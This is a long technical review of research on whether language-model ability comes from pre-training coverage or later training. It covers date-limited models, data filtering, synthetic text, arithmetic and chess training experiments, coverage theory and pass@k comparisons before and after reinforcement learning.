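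| Model | Text up to | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag, timeless topics | HellaSwag, rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (7.24 billion parameters) | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie (13 billion) | 1930 | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (4 billion) | 2025 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Guessing scores about 25% on these tests. Qwen3-4B scored 12 points lower when the scenes were written in old prose, which left it less than two points ahead of talkie. The scenes still needed the same common sense, so part of what looks like a modern model's better judgement is familiarity with modern writing. The date-limited models also have a little competence on questions from a century they never read about. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a harder set of science questions, level with GPT-2. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign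 of reasoning ability, although it is close to the score from guessing.

Several other projects use the same method. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

### Programming for a reader from 1930

Neither Python nor digital computers existed in 1930, so programming is a good test of what models can learn from old text. Levine and colleagues tested talkie, its twin and smaller pairs of models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

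The models trained only on old text solved far fewer problems than the web-trained models, but the share they solved rose slowly and steadily with the amount of training. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

The team's best example is a shift cipher. Talkie was given a function that applies a shift of 5 and had to write one that undoes it. It copied the line that applies the shift and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But in 100 attempts, a model that copied the line and occasionally changed a symbol would sometimes produce the same answer. The example would be stronger evidence if talkie gave this answer on most attempts.

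Old text does seem to teach a model to continue a pattern from examples in the prompt, the ability Amodei described in his story about house prices. This ability is general, because it works on a kind of text that was missing from training, but it is also shallow, since it did not extend to programs much different from the examples. On a much smaller scale, *Nothing from Something* (2026) found a related benefit in GPT-2-type models, which learned zero as a new number faster if they had first trained on ordinary language. The paper raises the possibility that the word "nothing" helped, which would make zero less new to the models than it seems.

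More examples help, but they also make the model familiar with programming, which defeats the purpose of the experiment. For *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 recorded runs of an AI agent doing software-engineering tasks. The resulting model fixed 4.48% of 446 real software bugs, averaged over five tests. The modern twin fixed 5.75% after the same fine-tuning, a difference of about six bugs.

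The twin was a poor programmer to begin with, and both talkie models scored so close to zero that the test could hardly have shown a large difference between them. Their similar scores are therefore weak evidence that reading the web hardly matters for programming once a model has had enough practice. For comparison, Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, reported 26.8% on a version of the same test for a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model with only 4 billion parameters, after training on 400,000 runs.

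### Text from after the cutoff

Some later text got into talkie's training data, although Levine and colleagues call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction". Asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team trained a classifier to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it can miss wrongly dated books, modern introductions and footnotes.

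Luo and colleagues tested for leaks of later information with 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. They counted an answer as fully correct if it gave the right year and some real information, and as partly correct if it gave only the information. The chat version of talkie was at least partly correct on 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For the best version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that had begun before 1913. The library's records gave the year each series started, so the filter let in later volumes.

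These rates are low, but the test is weak for TypewriterLM, which also could not recall most events from its own period. A model may be unable to answer a question about a document that was in its training text. Talkie's results on the programming test are more reassuring, because it could write only the simplest programs, and a model that had read much mislabelled Python would presumably have done better.

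Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Talkie's makers used Claude to judge its replies, and after RL one version answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and allowed the answers in their fine-tuning examples to contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

### Removing one field

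Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date miss a century of text on every subject. A more precise experiment removes one field and keeps the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. Its purpose was safety, since anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, but the design also suits the question of whether pre-training mainly supplies broader data.

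Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of the two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8% of the documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered model's token count.

On the usual multiple-choice test for this field, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can appear to know the subject when it doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did clearly worse than the unfiltered model. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

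O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing field back, using 305 million tokens of specialist text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this throughout, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after pre-training. The extra text was only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and they accept that a determined person could train for longer.

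This supports the coverage view for facts. The models did not infer the missing field from general science, and a modest amount of later training on text about it did not restore the knowledge. But facts of this kind are too arbitrary to deduce, so the result is little evidence against the view that pre-training teaches transferable skills. The filtered models did keep one such skill. They answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer, even though they had seen very little about the passage's field in training.

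The amount of related text that remains also matters. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed only the sentences that stated a fact, their models still learned more than half of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents across a field, which left their models much less to infer from. They note that filtering has worked less well against toxic language, and suggest that a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text.

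### Putting the missing text back

Some subjects are easier to restore. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) studied Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages so new or rare that models have seen almost no code in them. After further pre-training on 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit code and documentation, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 36.8% on HumanEval problems in that language, as good as a model four times its size that was fine-tuned instead.

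So 14 million tokens were enough to give a model a useful grasp of a new programming language, while 305 million did not restore a model's knowledge of a field of biology. The comparison is loose because the tests and models differ. A plausible reason for the difference is that a new language has loops, functions and lists like those in languages the model already knows, so the earlier text contained most of what the task needs. The model does transfer what it learned, but this depends on the earlier text covering related material.

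In the MoonBit study, the further pre-training used 27 times as much text as the fine-tuning, so the results don't establish that pre-training teaches better. Pre-training could use any file of code or page of documentation, while fine-tuning needed descriptions paired with solutions. This fits Patel's suggestion that pre-training simply has more data.

Some skills may be harder to add after pre-training. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model pre-trained only on error-free mathematics did not learn to correct mistakes from a short period of later training, and needed about as much training as in pre-training to do so.

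### Does the text have to be natural?

Developers can also replace training text with text written by another model. Machine-written text should be a poor substitute if pre-training works well because of the variety in what people write, but it could be better than the original if what matters is how much of the test the text covers, and how clearly.

Microsoft's Phi models made the second possibility well known in 2023. Gunasekar and colleagues trained the first, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on selected code from the web and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved about half of the HumanEval problems, more than many much larger models of the time. Because the exercises were similar in kind to the test problems, critics suspected that they had prepared the model for the test rather than taught it programming in general.

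*BeyondWeb* (2025) took 20 billion tokens of web text and replaced half with a model's continuations of the other half. Training on this mix matched the 46.2% average accuracy of training on all the natural text, and a more careful method of generating the machine-written text raised accuracy to 50.4%. *BhashaKritika* (2025) continued training a small Llama model on 50 billion tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages. The model's loss fell faster when the Indian-language text was machine-written than when it came from the web. The team attributed this to the web text being noisier.

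Natural text is therefore not essential, at least for these tests. But a model that writes a continuation of a web page draws on what it learned in its own pre-training, which used far more than 10 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* mainly compares training directly on the web with training on a digest of it written by a model that had trained on much more text, rather than natural with artificial text.

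Even the purest experiments have this problem. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares corpora that are entirely natural, entirely machine-written or a mixture. The machine-written text comes from Mistral 7B, a model trained on the web, which rewrites web pages or writes textbooks based on them. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), many developers now rewrite pre-training text to improve its presentation while keeping the information. The gain from cleaner transcription of old books suggests that presentation alone could explain a good part of the benefit of rewriting.

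### Almost no pre-training

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, went furthest in removing natural text. They compared models of the Qwen2.5 design in four sizes. Some started from random weights with no pre-training, some were first trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount, and some had Qwen2.5's full pre-training on 18 trillion tokens. All then had SFT on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions to either mathematics or programming problems. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ wrote the mathematics solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programming ones.

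The table shows results for the models with 7 billion parameters. The contest mathematics score is an average over four recent competitions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Pre-training | Then SFT on solutions? | MATH-500 | Contest mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 79.5% | 27.1% | 44.4% |
| 10 billion tokens | Yes | 88.0% | 39.2% | 52.3% |
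| 18 trillion tokens | Yes | 93.6% | 47.9% | 58.7% |
| 18 trillion tokens | No | 61.8% | 4.8% | 10.6% |

A model trained only on solutions beat Qwen2.5's base model on every test, even when the base model was marked leniently. One of the larger models without pre-training solved a 2025 contest problem, which was to find the number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It rewrote the numbers as b + 7 and 9b + 7, worked out that b + 7 must divide 56, and found the bases 21 and 49. It had learned English, algebra and how to check its work from the solutions alone. The datasets' makers had removed problems that closely resembled the tests, so simple copying is unlikely.

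Pre-training on ten billion tokens of general text closed more than half of the remaining gap at this size. Hassid and colleagues think the short pre-training taught the model basic language and gave it a better starting point, since the text was not chosen for mathematics or code. The smallest models did worse with this pre-training than without it.

These results favour coverage as the explanation for scores on these tests. If the broad text used in pre-training were the main source of skill at contest problems, models trained without it should have done very badly on them. Hassid and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training mostly fits models to the kinds of problem developers will test them on.

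They also looked for transfer between the two subjects and found none. Models fine-tuned on mathematics solved almost no programming problems, and models fine-tuned on code solved almost no mathematics problems, with or without full pre-training. This is to be expected without full pre-training, as the mathematics models had hardly seen a program. But the fully pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 61.8% of MATH-500 before fine-tuning and only 0.1% after fine-tuning on code. It could already solve these problems without transfer, so it had probably either forgotten how or stopped giving answers in the form that the marking program expected. These near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence about how well pre-training generalises.

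The experiment used SFT, not RL, which cannot start from random weights. The web also still influenced the training data. People wrote the problems, many of them on a mathematics forum, and the models that wrote the solutions had gone through both pre-training and RL. A student model trained on 100 billion tokens of their reasoning gets much of the benefit of that training indirectly. Testing how well models can learn from machine-written text without the web's influence would require generating that text with a model that was not trained on the web, such as talkie, which cannot yet write a programming textbook.

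## Synthetic arithmetic and chess: training runs where everything is known

Researchers can keep web data out of training by generating the text with a simple program instead of a web-trained model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, where they pre-trained small models only on program-generated arithmetic word problems. They therefore knew which problems each model had been trained on at every stage.

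### Problems about zoos and schools

Each problem starts as a network of quantities, some of which are calculated from others by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The program then turns the network into a word problem with one of three settings: animals in zoos, teachers and schools, or film festivals.

In one school problem, Westhaven City has three high schools, the same number of elementary schools and two medical schools, eight in all. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds. Evervale City has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, or 16. It has 22 schools in all, and two more elementary schools than high schools. The model has to work out that Evervale has two high schools.

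A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it needs, from 2 to 20 in these experiments. The program can present the same calculation as a story about lions and elephants, so the researchers could vary difficulty and setting separately. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions, then ran RL on about 200,000 more problems. They removed exact duplicates, so no test problem appeared word for word in training.

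Zhang and colleagues report both pass@1 and pass@128 because they measure different things. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points but pass@128 by only about 8, because the model could already solve the problem and has just become more reliable. A large rise in pass@128 means that the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

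With 128 attempts, a model could also reach a small answer like 2 by luck, so Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if the answer and every step of the working were right.

### When one setting is rare

In the main experiment on settings, the pre-training text was nearly all zoo problems, of every difficulty. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of it, and all had just two operations. RL then used zoo and school problems in equal numbers, at every difficulty.

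When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL did not make the model good at them. At 1%, RL improved the model on school problems of every difficulty, including those with 20 operations, and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points. School problems were half of the RL mixture in every case, so extensive practice during RL did not make up for seeing few or none in pre-training.

Two further experiments complicate the 1% figure. The table puts them alongside the main one.

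| School problems in pre-training | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, all with 2 operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, all with 2 operations | 50% | Transfer, even at 20 operations |
| 1%, all with 2 operations | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, all with 2 operations | 10% | pass@128 rose by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Strong transfer |

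0.1% was enough when the rare problems covered the full range of difficulty, but even 1% was not enough when RL included hardly any of them. The amount needed depends on what the rare examples contain and what RL adds, so 1% is not a general threshold.

The failures at 0% and 0.1% probably arose because GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model gets wrong every time. RL included about 100,000 school problems. At six attempts per problem, the number Zhang and colleagues use to estimate how much compute RL needs, a model makes about 600,000 attempts in one pass. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would earn about 600 rewards, while one that succeeds once in ten million would almost certainly earn none. In the experiments, models that had seen too few school problems did not improve their reward during RL.

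The 0% case is also an extreme test. The model had a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens and its training data contained no sentences about schools, so it may barely have been able to process the questions. Web text covers schools, zoos and film festivals, so a model trained on it would rarely have this problem.

The 1% case is more informative about generalisation. Its pre-training text contained long zoo problems and short school problems but no long school problems, yet the model learned to solve long school problems during RL. Perhaps the base model could already solve them occasionally, and RL made it do so reliably. Or RL may have progressed from short school problems to longer ones. Either way, the model combined skills it had learned separately, and it needed both stages of training to do so.

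### Problems harder than any in pre-training

To study difficulty, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model on all three settings in equal parts, with 2 to 10 operations per problem. Given 128 attempts, the model solved almost all problems in that range, some of those with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. They then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty.

On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever range of operations it trained on. On harder problems, RL on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. The model learned little from RL on 7 to 10 operations because the problems were too easy, and little from RL on 17 to 20 because it almost never solved them.

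RL raised g, the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks in the earlier formula. This generalisation was narrow, because the problems were unfamiliar only in length.

Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why researchers who compare pass@k before and after RL on full-size models reach opposite conclusions. They argue that mathematics and code are common in pre-training text, so RL can add little there except reliability. RL can add more on tasks that pre-training has barely covered, if the model sometimes succeeds at them. They recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails on its first try but solves within many attempts.

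The size of the gain from RL also depended on pre-training. In another experiment, RL stayed the same while the share of harder problems in the pre-training text, those near the top of the 2-to-10 range, varied. A larger share made the model better both before and after RL. But the gain from RL itself was greatest at a 20% share, at more than 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It was smaller at 50%, because the model had already learned more of what it could gain from RL during pre-training. The same RL method and data could therefore produce a large gain or a very small one, depending on the base model.

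### Dividing the budget between the two kinds of training

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, which in their study meant more next-token prediction on a narrower set of problems, 80% of them with 11 to 14 operations. They wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL.

This requires a common unit of compute. Ordinary training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. In GRPO, the model also has to generate the token (2 more) and a reference copy has to process it (another 2), which makes 10. A token of RL therefore takes 5/3 as much compute as a token of mid-training.

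Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the reverse split was best on problems with 15 to 20. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, although RL alone gave the best pass@128 on them once the budget was large.

Next-token prediction was therefore the better use of extra computation for problems like those in the training data, and RL was better for longer problems. We would expect the opposite if next-token prediction always generalised better. But RL had a good starting point only because next-token prediction had built the base model.

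### Why a lower loss can hide worse coverage

The arithmetic results suggest that RL needs a base model that sometimes gets the answer right. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues analyse this mathematically. Their coverage profile is the share of answers in the data that count as missing at level N:

Cov(N) = probability that P_data(y) / P_model(y) ≥ N, for an answer y drawn from the data

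A lower figure is better. Pre-training loss depends on the same ratio but averages its logarithm over all answers, so it can improve while the worst cases get worse. In an invented example, two models have learned from text in which half of the answers to a question are A, 40% are B and 10% are C, the only correct answer.

| | Training text | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 50% | 55.5% | 10% |
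| Probability of B | 40% | 44.4% | 85% |
| Probability of C (correct) | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Loss, in bits | 1.36 (the minimum) | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Cov(50) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance of a correct answer within 128 attempts | almost 100% | 12% | 99.9% |

Model 1 has the lower loss because it reproduces the common wrong answers almost exactly. But it makes C, the correct answer, 100 times too unlikely, so at N = 50 the whole 10% counts as missing. Model 2 is badly wrong about A and B, but it gives C half as often as the text does. In eight attempts at this question, RL would find the correct answer about 34% of the time with Model 2 and less than 1% of the time with Model 1. RL would therefore have far more correct answers to reinforce with Model 2, despite its higher loss.

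A low loss does limit how bad coverage can get. Chen and colleagues show that Cov(N) can never exceed

KL / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

where KL is the gap between the model's loss and the minimum, measured in natural logarithms. For Model 1 the gap is 0.53 bits, or 0.367 in natural logarithms. At N = 50 the limit is 0.367 / 2.93, or 12.5%, and the true figure is 10%. For Model 2 the limit is looser, at 19.5%, but the true figure is zero. The loss guarantees only that coverage is no worse than the limit, and the model with the better guarantee can have the worse coverage.

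The limit stops being useful for long answers because the gaps add up over the tokens. With a gap of just 0.01 per token, a solution of 1,000 tokens would have a total gap of 10 and a limit of 341%. Chen and colleagues' main result is that next-token prediction gives better coverage than this calculation suggests, and that coverage need not get worse as answers get longer.

In their simplest example, one answer in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, and a model trains on 1,000 answers. The model will probably see none of the unusual answers and so give them zero probability. Its expected loss is then infinite, because such answers do occur, even though it misses only 0.01% of all answers.

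They also saw loss and coverage move in opposite directions in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2-style models to find paths through networks of numbered points. In fine-tuning, 90% of the examples followed one rule for choosing between valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule, and working out which rule applied was too hard for the models. Coverage was best partway through fine-tuning, when the models had learned both kinds of example about equally well. After that, the models reduced their loss further by committing to the common rule, and coverage of the rare one got worse.

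*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a related mismatch in Qwen models. It compared five versions of a model with different amounts of SFT. The versions with the highest pass@1 before RL tended to do worst after it (a rank correlation of −0.75 over 15 runs), while those with more varied answers before RL tended to do better. A base model's pass@1 can therefore mislead developers about how much RL will improve it.

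Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for a real model, so *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@k with a large k as a substitute. This is another reason to report pass@128 for the arithmetic models.

Chen and colleagues' theory does not explain everything those models did, because it covers only tasks whose good answers are already in the data. In the 1% case, the pre-training text contained no solutions to long school problems, yet the model could solve them after RL. The theory covers only the probabilities of whole answers and leaves out skills that carry over from one answer to another. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could extend it to include what a model has learned internally.

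### What predicts the gain from RL in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the results of RL depend on pre-training. They used chess because records of human games are plentiful and a chess program can check every move. Their models learned to predict the next move in games played on the website Lichess in 2022. Each move is four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and any special event such as check.

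Shen and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on between about 200 million and 52 billion tokens. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations of a chess game before choosing a move. Next, they used RL to train the models on puzzles with a single best line of play, giving a reward only if every move was right. They had removed from the pre-training data every game that passed through a position from any of the training or test puzzles.

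They ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, saved at different points in pre-training, which made 36 combinations. They summarised the results in a formula:

Score after RL = level(pre-training loss) + slope(model size, pre-training tokens) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

C is the amount of computation used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The score is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt.

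Pre-training loss closely predicted the level, with lower loss going with a higher fitted score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 in absolute value at a small amount of RL and 0.99 at a large amount. The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation, depended mostly on the amount of pre-training data. Ten times as many tokens added a little under 2 percentage points to that gain, while a model ten times larger added between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

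Shen and colleagues compared ten models of 20 million parameters that had the same design and the same kind of RL but different amounts of pre-training. They estimated the score that each model would approach with unlimited RL. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss.

The best split of computation between pre-training and RL also changed with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At first, extra pre-training helped more than extra RL, but its benefit shrank as the model improved. RL mainly raised pass@1. For the larger models, it left pass@16 almost flat or slightly lower, and further pre-training could raise pass@16 more than the same amount of computation used for RL.

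Chen and colleagues' warning about loss may not apply to the chess models, whose loss was closely linked to their results after RL. The models all learned from the same body of games with the same objective, and differed only in size and amount of training. They were also too small or too briefly trained to have run out of things to learn, so a lower loss probably meant better coverage. After SFT, loss predicted pass@16 better than pass@1 (R² of 0.89 against 0.77), as one would expect if pre-training determines which moves a model can find at all.

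The experiment varied how much chess the models were trained on, but not the range of games it was drawn from. A model trained on more games has seen more positions like those in the puzzles, and may also understand chess better. Both would lower its loss and help it during RL, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between them.

### Did RL produce new play?

Shen and colleagues also examined whether RL finds moves that the model did not already favour. The simplest alternative is that RL only sharpens the model's preferences by raising each move's probability to some power and rescaling. Squaring probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. Sharpening keeps the moves in the same order, so it can't turn an unlikely move into the favourite.

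Sharpening explained only part of how RL changed the model's move probabilities. In a model of 50 million parameters, the best-fitting power rose from 1.05 to 1.35 during RL, but after 750 steps it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the probabilities before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. It also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which helps to explain why pass@16 barely improved.

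In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After RL, the right move was the most probable, though another wrong move also had substantial probability.

This is good evidence that RL does more than sharpen, but it does not show that RL produced play absent from the pre-training data. The comparison is with the model after SFT, and a model would almost certainly play a move with a probability of 4% at least once in 128 attempts. The researchers had removed games that reached the puzzle positions, so no model had seen the solution to a puzzle in its exact position. But the remaining games could contain the same tactic, such as a forced checkmate along the back row, in many other positions, and Shen and colleagues did not search for these.

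The models' written reasoning changed in a similar way. After RL, they considered a wider range of better moves, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with solutions longer than five moves.

### Do these results carry over to larger models?

Shen and colleagues checked whether the chess pattern also appears in text. They pre-trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and ran SFT and RL from 14 checkpoints. Checkpoints with lower pre-training loss again had better results after RL, and those with more pre-training improved faster during RL. This supports the formula, but it was a single pre-training run on text similar to the test, so it doesn't show how a model trained on the whole web would behave.

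They warn against using their exact figures for language models. The chess vocabulary has 81 tokens, every answer is clearly right or wrong, and playing needs no knowledge of the world. Even within chess, the formula was much less accurate at predicting results for a model larger than any it was fitted to. The typical error was about 1 to 2 percentage points when they left one of the three smaller sizes out of the fit, and almost 5 when they left out the largest.

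The 1% figure from the arithmetic study is even harder to apply to large models, because Zhang and colleagues never varied the size of the corpus. A model may need a subject to make up a certain share of its training text, or it may need a certain number of tokens on the subject, which here would be at most about 100 million (1% of 10 billion). In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a 1% share would be 100 billion tokens, which few subjects could reach, while 100 million tokens would be only 0.001% of the text. The two possibilities lead to very different predictions about which skills RL can improve in a large model.

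Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found that larger models better retain what they learn from rare examples, so a model a thousand times larger than those in the arithmetic study would probably need a smaller share. The study of MoonBit, the new programming language, also suggests that a model needs less text on a subject when it has already been trained on related text.

The finding that RL needs some initial success has held up on larger models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded Qwen models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that gave the quotation almost no probability beforehand failed to learn it at all. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which starts RL at early points in pre-training, found that a base model's pass@k indicates whether RL will help. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments in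 which changing the mix of pre-training text changed which behaviours RL later strengthened.

These results apply most clearly when a model is rewarded only for complete success. Partial credit lets it learn before it first succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 points. They did not try this on the school problems missing from pre-training, where it might have made the most difference.

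## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability the base model lacked

In the arithmetic and chess experiments, researchers knew what each model had trained on before RL, so they could see that RL extended some skills and failed to start others. They rarely know this about full-size models, so the debate there has relied on a cruder comparison of how often a model solves a problem before and after RL. If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, any wider ability in the finished model must have come from earlier training.

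In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL adds little reasoning ability that the base model lacked. Much of the later work on the question either supports or disputes their result.

### One attempt or many

The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one on 10% of its attempts and the other on 1%. After RL, it solves the easier one on 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

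| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 50% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained model at 18 attempts. RL has made the model far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it has also removed a solution the base model had, and pass@1 can't detect that loss.

Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other groups had trained by RL. On six sets of mathematics problems, the RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one of these sets, Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an RL model was nearly 30 points ahead at one attempt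 but still fell behind with more attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

The sets of problems solved before and after RL are also consistent with RL adding little ability the base model lacked. One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, a model solved 23 before RL and 20 after it, and only one of the 20 was new.

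When k is large, a model can succeed by lucky guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include it about 64% of the time. The team therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working. The overall pattern stayed the same on the 18 that were left. The team also read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, and the RL model to four.

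*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a less favourable picture of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. A second language model checked the reasoning as well as the answer, and it found faulty steps behind many of the base model's correct answers. The RL model's score stayed high even under the strictest check. Six hand-checked problems are too few to settle the question, but an automatic checker may favour the tidy style that RL produces. The programming results are better evidence, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. On those problems too, the models did better at large k before RL.

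### How much RL narrows a model

Yue and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that RL often shrinks the range of problems a model can solve. This looks avoidable from their own figures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
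|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. In the next 300 steps, the model gained another 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4. That looks like overfitting to a small training set. Three of the five other RL algorithms tested left pass@256 on the new problems slightly above the base model's.

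*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) develops this explanation. (RLVR is RL with rewards that a program can check.) It reports that a fair number of the problems a base model failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during RL. Most of these gains came early, while losses on other problems kept accumulating, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Luck could account for some of the gains. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a second batch of 256 would usually include a success without any training. Luck is less likely to explain why total pass@256 rose above the base model's when the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, those with no success in eight attempts.

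The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL applied directly to a model partway through pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions, pass@32 rose, then fell slightly after RL. They suspect the model had little left to discover because it had already seen correct solutions to the same questions.

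Longer RL training doesn't always narrow a model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that a 2025 project called ProRL argued that prolonged RL can let a model solve problems the base model had failed on despite extensive sampling.

The narrowing therefore depends on how people run RL. Results on mathematics tests have largely supported the other half of the case, that most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy comes from better use of existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before a short run of RL and right afterwards. The model from before RL solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also found modest signs of real improvement after longer training.

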